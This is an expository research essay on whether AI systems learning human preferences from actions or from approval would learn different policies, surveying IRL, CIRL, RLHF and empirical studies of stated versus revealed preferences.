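# Whether learning human preferences from actions or from approval leads to different policies

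## The question and the two kinds of learner it compares

Preference learning is a branch of AI research that studies how a system can infer what people want from evidence about them. Designers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. There are two main kinds of evidence. Action data are records of what people do when choosing for themselves, such as what they eat, click on or watch to the end. Approval data are people's judgements of actions or outcomes, given as ratings, comparisons or written instructions. Preferences inferred from action data are called revealed preferences, and those inferred from approval data are called stated preferences. What people do often differs from what they approve of, so a system that learns from one kind of data may behave differently from one that learns from the other.

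Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing, and ask whether the host should refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl away. In a made-up example, the guest, Nora, goes to 100 parties with a bowl in reach and eats the chips at 80 of them. The morning after each party, the host asks whether she would rather have an evening with chips or without, and she picks the evening without 90 times out of 100.

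Now suppose a machine is the host. An action learner infers preferences from action data, so it counts 80 evenings out of 100 and refills the bowl. An approval learner infers them from approval data, so it counts 90 mornings out of 100 and takes the bowl away. Each machine has learned a policy, a rule for what an agent does in each situation. If Nora both eats salad and approves of eating it, the two machines treat the salad bowl alike. Across the two bowls, their policy disagreement, the share of situations in which their policies choose differently, is then one in two.

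Nora's record doesn't settle whether the approval learner got her preferences right. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the approval learner. They split a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and count the second self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. But they adopt this as a perspective, and her record is also consistent with another explanation. She may enjoy the chips and dislike admitting it to her host.

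### Martin's proposal

The idea of comparing the two learners comes from Sammy Martin, who proposed it in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety. The comment responds to a problem in Stuart Armstrong's post of 18 August 2020, *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020). The post describes an agent whose actions result from its beliefs, preferences and biases, where a bias is a systematic way in which the agent's choices depart from what its beliefs and preferences would recommend. An observer sees only the actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had proved that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases. Someone has to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a bias, and which cannot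 be derived from behaviour.

Armstrong sketches two scenarios for how many labelled examples the system needs. In the optimistic one, a handful is enough. Programmers tell the system that anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate) is a bias in particular cases, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. From these labels the system forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then read psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels as information about people's minds, where before it could treat them only as more human behaviour to predict.

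In the pessimistic scenario, the labels do not help the system separate preferences from biases. The two use much of the same machinery in the brain, and some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. Armstrong's example is anchoring, which he considers formally very close to a taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. A system that generalises from a few examples would then build a category of "preference" that mixes preferences with biases. Corrections would fix the category for cases similar to the corrected ones but leave it wrong for less similar cases. Armstrong thinks greater intelligence would not help, because the categories have no sharp boundaries to find. The ease with which people read one another's preferences does not settle the matter, because they rely on a theory of mind that the system would first have to extract from the same mixture.

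Martin accepted that some outside information is necessary and suggested a cheap source of it. His argument runs in steps:

1. A person's beliefs and preferences are the same whether the person is acting or approving.
2. The process that turns them into a response can differ. Martin calls the one behind actions the "action selector" and the one behind judgements the "approval selector", and supposes that they carry different biases.
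3. When a person does one thing and approves another, the beliefs and preferences have stayed put, so whatever varied between the two selectors "must be bias".
4. A learner that receives both kinds of data can therefore locate some biases by looking at what changes, with fewer labels from its programmers.

Martin's main example is impatience, where people discount the future more steeply in what they do than in what they say they want. Suppose an evening of chips gives Nora immediate pleasure worth 3 and later discomfort worth −4. Let β, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to later consequences relative to immediate ones. If β is 0.5 when she acts, the evening scores 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she eats the chips. If β is 1 when she judges, it scores 3 − 4 = −1, so she disapproves. Her preferences, the 3 and the −4, are the same in both cases. Martin calls a learner "dual-channel" if it recovers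 these preferences from the two responses together and sets β aside as bias.

He wrote that approval is typically a "less (or at least differently) biased response", so it still has biases. If the action and approval selectors share a bias, approval only adds more of the same information, which improves accuracy but doesn't remove the bias. Some labelling would still be necessary, and how much the method would reduce it is an empirical question. He thought the method would help somewhat even in Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, unless switching from action to approval changes people's preferences and beliefs more than it changes their biases. Racial bias, one of Armstrong's awkward cases, does at least vary between action and approval.

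The argument depends mostly on step 1, which can fail. Nora may be hungry at the party and full the next morning. Armstrong concedes in a footnote that one can describe this either as a preference for eating that depends on hunger or as a fixed preference for eating when hungry, and that no clear line divides the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* likewise reports that feeding behaviour follows blood sugar, and describes it as plausible to treat such changes as changes of preference. Nora's beliefs may also change if she reads about salt over breakfast. In either case, something other than bias contributes to the gap between her act and her judgement. Even if the gap is entirely due to bias, the learner can't tell from the gap alone which selector is responsible. Nora would give the same two responses if she weighed chips correctly at the party but exaggerated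 their harm in front of her host.

Martin's proposal to begin by checking the facts combines three empirical questions. How often do people approve of something other than what they do? Do biases of different strengths cause these divergences? Do the policies that machines learn from the two kinds of data differ? The answer to one question doesn't necessarily determine the answers to the others. If Nora's answers in the morning come from new beliefs, her approval diverges from her actions without a difference in bias. If she approved of the evening without chips on only 40 mornings out of 100, the approval learner would assign a lower value to chips than the action learner does, but both would still refill the bowl.

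### Inverse reinforcement learning, CIRL and RLHF

Martin named two existing methods as a starting point for the third question. Both build on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Reward is a number that measures how good an outcome or a stretch of behaviour is, and a reward function assigns that number to every case. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes the reward function, while in preference learning the system tries to infer it from people.

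Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's preferences from their behaviour. The system watches someone act, assumes that they are doing well or nearly well by their own standards, and searches for a reward function that would explain their actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using IRL on its own. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should aim to get coffee for that person, not for itself. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot how to do it, and plain IRL doesn't allow for a person who slows down to teach.

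Their alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called assistance games. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and each sees what the other does. Both receive the same reward, given by the person's reward function. That function depends on a parameter θ, which the person learns at the start and the robot does not. Because the reward is shared, the robot benefits from finding out θ, and the person benefits from letting it do so. For years, CIRL was applied only to toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended it to a building task in Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant cut a simulated builder's block placements and removals from about 200 to 158 while more of the house got finished, and it also saved real players work.

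Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from people's judgements of behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that run at the same time. The system acts in a game or robot simulation and adjusts its policy to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. A contractor compares pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip or calls it a tie. The reward model then adjusts to fit the contractor's answers. People had to judge less than one per cent of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Developers of language models use the same method with text. Annotators choose between two answers to a query, a reward model turns the choices into scores, and further training makes high-scoring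 answers more likely (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

### One formula for acts and comparisons

Different as these methods look, they commonly rest on the same model of the person. Someone faces a set of options, and picks option c with probability proportional to exp(λR(c)), where R(c) is the reward of that option. Written out in full:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\lambda R(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\lambda R(c'))}$$

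The sum in the denominator runs over every option the person could have picked. The noise parameter λ sets how reliably the person picks the option they value more. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. The λ a learner assumes affects how well it learns. In a navigation task where a simulated person demonstrated paths through a grid to a robot, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the robot's regret, the reward it lost by not knowing the true reward function. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed a middling λ. If λ is too low, the robot dismisses the person's choices as chance, and if it is too high, many different reward functions predict the same path.

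Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how far the formula stretches. (They write β for the noise parameter, which has nothing to do with the β of impatience.) Two things have to be specified for each kind of signal: the set of options, and a "grounding" that translates each option into behaviour that has a reward. For a pairwise comparison the set has two members, A and B, and the formula shrinks to

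$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\exp(\lambda R(A))}{\exp(\lambda R(A)) + \exp(\lambda R(B))}$$

When λ is 1 and reward is summed over each clip, this is the rule that Christiano and colleagues fitted, except that they also allowed a 10 per cent chance that the contractor answers at random. For an act, the set contains everything the person might have done at that moment. The learner has to guess these options because nobody lists them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If a host wrongly assumes that Nora turned down a salad, the host will overestimate how much she likes chips. Switching a robot off counts as a choice between pressing the off button and doing nothing. The rule also covers praise and blame, provided the learner allows for the finding that people reward a robot relative to what they expected of it.

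With λ = 1, the formula converts Nora's choices between an evening with chips and one without into differences in reward. Her evening choices, 80 for chips and 20 against, give chips an advantage of ln(80/20), about 1.4. Her morning choices, 10 for and 90 against, give chips a disadvantage of ln(90/10), about 2.2. Jeon and colleagues also give a rule for combining signals, which is to multiply their probabilities if each signal depends only on the reward function plus independent noise. Applied to Nora, the rule pools 90 choices for chips with 110 against and gives chips a disadvantage of about 0.2, which is close to indifference and doesn't describe her at the party or at breakfast.

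The rule permits a separate λ for each signal, but this doesn't solve the problem. For any non-negative λ, the formula gives the more rewarding of two options at least half of the probability. So no single reward function can make Nora likely to eat the chips and also likely to reject them, however noisy she is in either role. Martin had this limitation in mind when he cited reward-rational choice as work that uses several sources of information to make preference learning more accurate, but not to learn from the sources' disagreements. To use the disagreement, a learner needs a term for bias in at least one of the two signals.

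### Whether CIRL reveals and RLHF states

Martin expected CIRL to extract revealed preferences, since it learns from what people do, and RLHF to extract stated ones. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it isn't accurate as a definition of the two learners.

The two methods overlap. Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as an instance of CIRL in which the person can only state preferences. Someone who tested "CIRL" against "RLHF" could therefore, taking the terms literally, give both methods the same preference comparisons.

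People in CIRL also choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and can make two items. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples and, without the robot, would make two of them, worth 1.02. The robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1 in the robot's output. An observer who read the even split as a plain revealed preference would wrongly conclude that the person values the two items equally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) also treats each human action as both earning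 reward and signalling to the assistant, and places the tension between these two roles at the core of the problem.

RLHF can also learn from behaviour. At Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) kept RLHF's reward model for scoring replies but changed where the labels came from. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* tests three kinds of label. Two use action data. One counts a reply as good if the user goes on chatting afterwards, and the other counts it as bad if the user presses the button for a new reply. The third uses approval data, the stars that users give. The rest of the method can stay the same. The team used the scores to pick the best of several candidate replies and left the reinforcement learning step for later. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, combined action and approval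 data in one system. Their main reward model learned from annotators' comparisons, and they selected some of the training replies with two further models, one predicting whether a user would write again within ten minutes and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

The words "revealed" and "stated" are no more clear-cut than the names of the algorithms, because a comparison is itself a choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting an RLHF reward model is maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model, the same statistical procedure that economists apply to purchases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret a person's answer to a question about preferences: as an introspective report on a state of mind, or as behaviour that a wish for privacy or status can influence. On the second reading, an approval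 learner also observes choices, in this case choices about what to say.

Researchers draw the line between stated and revealed preferences in different places. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), an economics paper, uses "revealed" for what people choose in real life and "stated" for what they say they would choose in a hypothetical situation. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment on AI agents that decide on people's behalf, compares people's choices with their written instructions. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) study 1,396 people who first reported how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety in an AI's answers, and then scored answers from 1 to 100. They call the survey responses stated preferences and the scores revealed preferences, but under Martin's labelling the scores would be stated preferences.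 Anyone comparing findings on "stated versus revealed preferences" across these literatures therefore has to check what people did in each study.

Learning from behaviour has its own difficulty, because people don't consider everything they do. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, when an item in a feed appeals to a person's impulsive self, the person continues to the next item before the forward-looking self can decide whether to stay. The forward-looking self decides only when the item has no such appeal. A long session can therefore mean that the person values the feed or that the impulsive self made most of the decisions, and the log of clicks looks similar either way. The choice formula still fits such a log and returns a reward function, but it is unclear whose preferences that function represents.

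What a learner recovers thus depends more on its data than on the name of its algorithm. Sorting the signals by what the person did gives a more usable division:

| Signal | Example | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| A user sends another message | Irvine and colleagues; Nie and colleagues | Action |
| A user asks for a new reply | Irvine and colleagues | Action, though dissatisfaction prompts it |
| A user gives stars or a thumbs-up | Irvine and colleagues; Nie and colleagues | Approval |
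| An annotator picks the more engaging of two replies | Nie and colleagues | Approval, often of a reply to somebody else |
| A contractor picks the better of two clips | Christiano and colleagues | Approval |
| A player breaks a block that the assistant put too high | Laidlaw and colleagues | Action that also corrects the assistant |

The annotator's row matters because Martin's argument compares a person's acts with the same person's judgements. At Meta, annotators supplied the comparisons and users supplied the behaviour. If reward models learned from those two sources disagreed, the cause could be that annotators and users want different things, so the disagreement would not be evidence of bias in either group. Chai's records come closer to allowing a same-person comparison. The company asked users for star ratings on about 5 per cent of replies, and where a user gave one, the records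 show both the rating and whether that user kept talking.

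## Measuring how often people approve of something other than what they do

Measuring divergence requires at least a rating and a behaviour from the same user, as in Chai's records. Both signals must also concern the same options. A divergence occurs when a person chooses one option but approves more of another, and the rate of divergence is the share of cases in which this happens. Chai's users could ignore the request for stars, so its records could only provide a divergence rate for replies that received a rating. A study designed to measure divergence would collect a judgement in every case, or in a random sample of cases.

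It would also collect each signal more than once, because the same person can act or judge differently on different occasions. Take a second made-up guest, Omar, who eats the chips at 80 parties out of 100, as Nora does, but approves of eating them on 90 mornings out of 100, while she approves on only 10. Omar has no standing conflict between what he does and what he approves of. Yet a researcher who observes him at one party and on one morning, both picked at random, would find that his act and his judgement differ with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. For Nora the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

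Repeats make it possible to remove this noise. Let e<sub>A</sub> be the chance that an act departs from what the person usually does, and e<sub>J</sub> the chance that a judgement departs from what the person usually says. The chance that exactly one of the two departs is

$$x = e_A(1 - e_J) + e_J(1 - e_A)$$

If d is the share of cases in which the usual act and the usual judgement differ, the researcher will observe a divergence rate D of

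$$D = d(1 - x) + (1 - d)x, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{D - x}{1 - 2x}$$

We can calculate the error rates from the repeats, because two acts by the same person in the same situation differ with probability 2e<sub>A</sub>(1 − e<sub>A</sub>), and the same holds for judgements with their own error rate. Both guests have an x of 0.26, but the formula for d gives 1 for Nora and 0 for Omar.

The correction assumes that lapses in the two signals are independent and that the person's usual answers don't change between rounds. Either assumption could be false. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are, so the correction removes too little noise. A longer gap between rounds makes people less likely to remember their answers but gives their preferences more time to change. The measurement itself may also change preferences. Franklin,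 Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour often precedes and causes a preference. Nora, for example, may acquire a taste for chips by eating them. Randomising whether the act or the judgement comes first would at least show whether the order matters.

### Stated prices, real payments and intentions

Since the 1970s, economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. In a survey where no money changes hands, participants put a value on something, such as a hunting permit or a pint of strawberries. The same people or a similar group then get the chance to buy it with real money. Researchers call the difference between the two amounts hypothetical bias and usually express it as the stated amount divided by the amount paid.

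Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, tested the common belief that people overstate their valuations two- or threefold. They collected 83 ratios of hypothetical to real valuations from 28 studies, including only studies that used the same method for both. The mean ratio was 2.60, which fits the belief, but the median was only 1.35. A few very large ratios, one of them above 25, raised the mean. A 2001 meta-analysis had been less strict about which studies it included, and when Murphy and colleagues reworked its data, they found that one of its main conclusions depended on two extreme values from a single study.

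Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) later found a similar result with more data. In *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, they collected 462 ratios from 87 studies. The median was 1.41 and the mean 2.11, so the typical overstatement was about 40 per cent.

How much people overstate depends on how the researcher asks, so a ratio of 1.4 reflects the questionnaire as well as the people. Some surveys warn people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate (economists call this "cheap talk"), and some ask afterwards how certain they are. Atozou and colleagues report a median of 1.08 for ratios from studies that used such a correction, and 1.58 for the rest. In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, which covered 131 studies, Penn and Hu (2018) found that both techniques reduced the gap, as did giving people sets of options to choose from and persuading them that their answers would have consequences.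 In *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, Penn and Hu (2023) report that the certainty question can overcorrect, turning overstatement into understatement.

The average overstatement also doesn't show how many choices change. Suppose three people would really pay $5, $10 and $20 for a mug, and each overstates by a factor of 1.41, giving $7.05, $14.10 and $28.20. If the mug costs $12, the second person says yes in the survey but doesn't buy the mug in the shop, while the other two do as they said, so one choice in three reverses. If the mug costs $9, nobody reverses. And if all three overstate the value of every mug by the same factor, their rankings of the mugs don't change. The average valuation shifts by 41 per cent in each case, but an agent that picks mugs for these people needs information about the reversals.

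The published data rarely allow anyone to count the people who approve of something other than what they do. In about 86 per cent of the observations that Atozou and colleagues gathered, one group of people stated a value and a different group paid. Murphy and colleagues had to leave out 13 studies that reported only the percentage of participants who said yes with and without real money, because these gave no prices from which to calculate a ratio. Those studies come closer to measuring a choice, but the two percentages still show only the net difference in yes answers.

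More basically, hypothetical bias doesn't match Martin's question, because people who say what they would pay are predicting an action, which is different from approving of it. Nora could accurately predict that she will eat the chips at the next party and still wish that she wouldn't. Her hypothetical bias would be close to zero, even though she would usually disapprove of what she did. Conversely, someone could overestimate how much they will give to a charity and still approve of the smaller amount they give.

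Intentions are closer to approval, because people often intend what they think they ought to do. The psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimate in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016) that people carry out about half of their intentions. The estimate covers only people who formed an intention, so it doesn't mean that people act against their approval half of the time. If 40 people out of 100 intend to exercise and 20 of them do, and 3 of the other 60 exercise anyway, then 23 people in 100 did something other than they intended. Some of the 20 who failed may have forgotten or found the gym closed. They didn't get to choose between exercising and staying at home, so their failure doesn't show that they preferred to stay at home.

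### Choice, happiness and what people want themselves to choose

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people which option in a pair they would choose and which would make them happier, then counted how often the two answers differed. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allows seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allows six. The 2,699 respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Most of them answered both questions about the same pair.

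The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time, but agreement varied widely with the decision, and reversals affected the totals in different ways. The rows below include only respondents who answered both questions. The Cornell rows also leave out students who expected both options to make them equally happy.

| Decision and sample | Would choose the first option | Expect more happiness from the first option | Give conflicting answers |
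|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, Denver | 59% | 70% | 13% |
| Higher income or higher income relative to others, Denver | 54% | 52% | 10% |
| Apple or orange, Cornell | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| Sleep or income, Cornell | 30% | 52% | 24% |
| A career that follows one's interests or a practical one, Cornell | 30% | 62% | 38% |

In the Denver question about relative income, one person in ten gave conflicting answers, but 6 per cent did so in one direction and 4 per cent in the other, so comparing only the averages would have shown almost no difference. Among the Cornell students choosing a career, almost all the conflicts ran in the same direction. Most students expected to be happier following their interests, but most would have chosen the practical career.

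A learner that had to make one recommendation to all the Denver patients would pick the job with more sleep whichever answer it learned from. If it chose for each patient separately, its recommendation would depend on which answer it used for 13 per cent of them. For the career decision, even the single recommendation would depend on which answer it used.

People may approve of things other than happiness. After the question about choice, Benjamin and colleagues asked many of the Denver and Cornell respondents, if limited to these two options, "which would you want yourself to choose?" This question is much closer to what Martin meant by approval. In 28 per cent of cases, people wanted themselves to choose something other than what they expected to choose. Choice conflicted with happiness less often in the same surveys, in 11 to 22 per cent of cases depending on the wording and the sample.

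The 28 per cent figure is probably the best single estimate available of the rate Martin asked about, but it has two weaknesses. First, all the choices were hypothetical, so the "action" in the comparison is a person's forecast of what they would do. People who overestimate their willpower would report no conflict on a question where their behaviour would show one. Second, the figure includes noise. If people change 10 per cent of their answers when they meet each question again, and lapses in the two answers are independent, the formula above lowers the rate from 28 to 22.5 per cent. If they change 20 per cent, it falls to about 13 per cent.

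Benjamin and colleagues (2011) surveyed 230 of the Cornell students twice, weeks or months apart. They used the second round to correct for inconsistent answers in a regression that predicts choice from expected happiness and eleven other considerations, such as family happiness and sense of purpose. Their web appendix reports that, for these students, a one-point rise in expected happiness (on a seven-point scale) went with a rise in choice (on a six-point scale) of 0.49 points before the correction and 0.77 after it. Inconsistent answers had therefore lowered the estimate by more than a third. Several other considerations still predicted choice after the correction, so inconsistency doesn't fully explain why choice differs from expected happiness. Near-ties don't seem to fully explain it either, since most students said they would "definitely" or "probably" choose one of the options.

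People who are asked both questions may adjust one answer to match the other, or may assume that a researcher who asks two questions wants two different answers. To check for this, the team asked some respondents only one of the questions. Over the 13 decisions they could compare, the share preferring an option differed between the two questions by 10.8 percentage points on average when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each. Asking the same people both questions seems to have exaggerated the gap, but about two-thirds of it remained when different people answered.

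When the researchers asked the students about choices that went against their expected happiness, 7 per cent called them a mistake and 73 per cent said they were not. (Most of the others said they had never made such a choice.) Twenty-three per cent thought they would later regret their choice. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against that of family and friends, or short-lived happiness against a career. Choosing against expected happiness is therefore poor evidence that someone has made a mistake.

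### What news readers name and what they open

Unlike the surveys, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses data on real behaviour, from the logs of a mobile news app between January and June 2026. Users had selected the news categories that interested them, and the logs recorded which articles they opened. Park had both a profile and clicks that could be matched to articles for 698 users. For 77 per cent of them, the category they opened most was among their stated interests.

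Much of this agreement would occur by chance. When Park shuffled the profiles among readers, a reader's most-read category still appeared in the profile they were assigned 62 per cent of the time. Random profiles of the same size, with categories drawn according to their popularity, gave 55 per cent. These baselines are high because readers resemble one another and a single category drew 69 per cent of all clicks. Agreement with a reader's own profile is 41 per cent of the way from the shuffled baseline to perfect agreement, and 50 per cent of the way from the random one.

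A stricter measure gives a lower figure. Park compared each user's stated interests with their three most-read categories, dividing the number of categories that appeared on both lists by the number of distinct categories across the two. A reader who names politics, sport and technology, but mostly reads politics, crime and weather, shares one category out of five and scores 0.2. The median score was also 0.2, and the mean was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled profiles.

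The remaining 23 per cent of users did not necessarily read things they disapprove of. A user who didn't tick "crime" may have nothing against reading about it. The app also influenced what people could open, as social media feeds do. Headline sections produced 65 per cent of the clicks, and an important story attracts readers who have no interest in its category. A click records only that someone opened an article, even if it disappointed them after the first line.

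Noise again explains part of the gap. The third of users whose clicks matched their profiles worst had a median of two clicks, compared with eight for the third who matched best, and two clicks are weak evidence of what somebody usually reads. When Park kept only the 302 users with at least five clicks, mean overlap rose from 0.23 to 0.30. The app kept only the current version of each profile, which users could edit at any time, so some of the agreement may come from people who updated their interests to match what they had been reading.

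Splitting the clicks by date would have given a repeat measurement of what each user reads. If a user's most-read category from January to March often differs from the one from April to June, then a good part of the disagreement with the profile is ordinary variation in reading. A repeat measurement of the profile would take a second questionnaire. With both repeats, the correction for noise could apply to real behaviour, although the questionnaire would still have to include questions about what people approve of reading as well as what interests them.

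### Why these rates have no meaningful average

It is tempting to line up these figures and settle on something like a quarter. But they count different things.

| Evidence | Signals compared | What one observation is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atozou and colleagues | Price stated and price paid | The average valuations in one experiment | Median ratio 1.41 |
| Sheeran and Webb | Intention and later behaviour | An intention | About half carried out |
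| Benjamin and colleagues | Expected choice and expected happiness | One person's answers about one decision | 17% conflict |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Expected choice and the choice people want themselves to make | One person's answers about one decision | 28% conflict |
| Park | Articles opened and interests selected | One person over six months | 23% of users have a most-read category outside their interests |

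Converting a ratio of prices into a rate of conflicting choices requires knowing every participant's valuation and the price they faced. The rates themselves depend heavily on whether they are calculated per answer or per person. In the same Cornell questionnaires, about 22 per cent of answers conflicted with expected happiness, but 82 per cent of the students gave at least one conflicting answer over ten decisions, and none did so on all ten.

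The stakes also differ. Opening a news article takes a moment and costs nothing, and answering a survey question about a career doesn't commit anyone to that career. Murphy and colleagues found that overstatement grew with the amount stated. Their model predicts almost no overstatement at a stated value of $10 and overstatement by a factor of two at $32.50, so a rate measured on small purchases may not hold for large ones.

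Researchers also choose which options to present, and this may matter most. Benjamin and colleagues weren't sure they would find any conflicts, so for their early surveys they looked for decisions in which happiness might not be the only consideration. They included the apple and the orange as a check, because they expected choice and happiness to agree there. Experiments that isolate one bias go further and present options on which that bias should appear. This is a sensible way to test whether an effect exists, but the resulting rate applies only to the options the experimenter selected.

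Even within one decision, the rate depends on the terms. The Denver patients considered two careers in art, one that would leave a lasting legacy and pay $40,000 a year, and a commercial one that would leave no legacy and whose salary the researchers varied. When the commercial career paid $42,000, 3 per cent of respondents gave an answer about choice that conflicted with their answer about life satisfaction, compared with 17 per cent when it paid $80,000. Among those whose answers were consistent as the salary rose, 22 per cent gave conflicting answers for at least one of the three salaries they saw, but only 3 per cent did for all three. For most of those who gave conflicting answers, the conflict appeared only when the salary was high enough to change their choice but not high enough to change what they thought would satisfy them.

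### What a representative estimate would require

A representative estimate needs a sample of decisions as well as a sample of people. Benjamin and colleagues moved towards this by asking 102 University of Chicago students to list their top three decisions of the past day, month and two years, and of their whole lives. They used the answers to write four of the Cornell scenarios. Conflict with expected happiness averaged 26 per cent over those four, compared with 5 per cent for fruit. But "top decisions" are the ones people remember and consider important. To include less memorable or important decisions, a researcher could contact participants at random moments and record whatever they are choosing at the time, including the options they turn down.

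For each of these decisions, the researcher would ask participants which option they approve of choosing. The question needs to be asked at different times, because Nora may give one answer beside the bowl and another at breakfast, and averaging the two would hide the difference. Some participants should not be asked about approval, because people who expect to judge their own behaviour may behave better. Comparing the two groups' choices would show how large that effect is.

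Repeats are harder to get in daily life than in a survey, because the same decision seldom comes back in the same form. Routine choices such as lunch, bedtime or an evening's viewing come closest. For decisions that people make once, such as choosing a career, researchers can repeat only the judgement and must assume how noisy the action is. Noise also increases the number of observations a study needs. If random lapses alone would produce a mismatch in 20 per cent of cases, the correction divides by 0.6, and the study needs nearly three times as many observations to reach the same precision.

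Finally, the estimate has to weight each kind of decision by how often it occurs. The Cornell rates for conflict with happiness were 5 per cent for fruit and 26 per cent for the four important decisions. The overall rate is about 7 per cent if nine decisions in ten resemble choosing fruit and the rest resemble the important ones, but between 15 and 16 per cent if the split is even. A designer building an assistant for career advice should instead measure the rate for careers, where it was 38 per cent.

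## Deciding whether a bias causes the difference

Even if a good study established that people approve of something other than what they do in 28 per cent of their decisions, after correcting for noise, Martin's proposal would still need evidence that biases cause those divergences. Other things can change between an act and a judgement, such as what the person knows or how hungry they are. A learner that attributed every divergence to bias would overrule people whose judgements differed from their acts only for these reasons.

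### Other causes of the same gap

Repeated measurements expose random error, as they did for Omar. Without them, the direction of the switches gives a rougher test. If Omar takes the chips with the same probability p on two occasions, he has a p(1 − p) chance of switching from chips to no chips and the same chance of switching the other way. Across a group, random error therefore produces about as many switches in each direction, while a bias produces more switches in the direction it favours. The test can mislead when one signal is much noisier than the other. If people answered at random on one occasion and carefully on the next, most switches would be towards the option they prefer. But noise only moves a person's choices towards an even split, so it can't make someone usually pick what they would otherwise usually reject.

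If Nora's disapproval comes from an article about salt that she read after the party, the cause is different information. The host could test this by giving the article to half of the guests before the party. If what those guests eat matches their later judgment, and only the other guests show a gap, the article explains the gap.

A person's role can also differ between the two signals. Someone may drive fast when alone but, as a passenger, ask the driver to slow down. The passenger can't brake and doesn't get the fun of driving, so even an unbiased person could want different speeds in the two seats. A researcher who used people's own driving as action data and their ratings as passengers as approval data would confuse the effect of the role with the effect of the signal. To separate these effects, each participant has to choose a speed and judge it in both seats. If drivers approve of the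 speed they drive at, and passengers approve of the slower speed they ask for, the difference comes from the role.

The difference may also come from a wish to look good. Franklin and colleagues note that people may not report their preferences honestly, and Nora is answering the person who bought the chips. The host could put the same question to some guests in person and to others on an anonymous slip of paper. If guests reject the chips 90 per cent of the time in person but 60 per cent of the time on paper, a good part of the disapproval was meant to impress the host. This wish is itself a bias, but it affects the judgement rather than the act, so a learner that relied on approval would correct the wrong signal.

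Finally, preferences may change between the two measurements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have changed her mind about how she wants to live, and her instructions alone can't distinguish the two. Recording both her choices and her approval at both times would help. If Alice orders fast food in June, approves of it then and also chooses it for July, her preferences have probably changed, but if she orders it while wishing that she wouldn't, they probably haven't.

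### Beliefs about what an agent can do

When people judge an AI system's behaviour instead of their own, their beliefs about how capable the system is also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge an action partly by what they expect the system to do next. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who expects it to swerve will prefer the longer road, even if both care equally about speed and safety.

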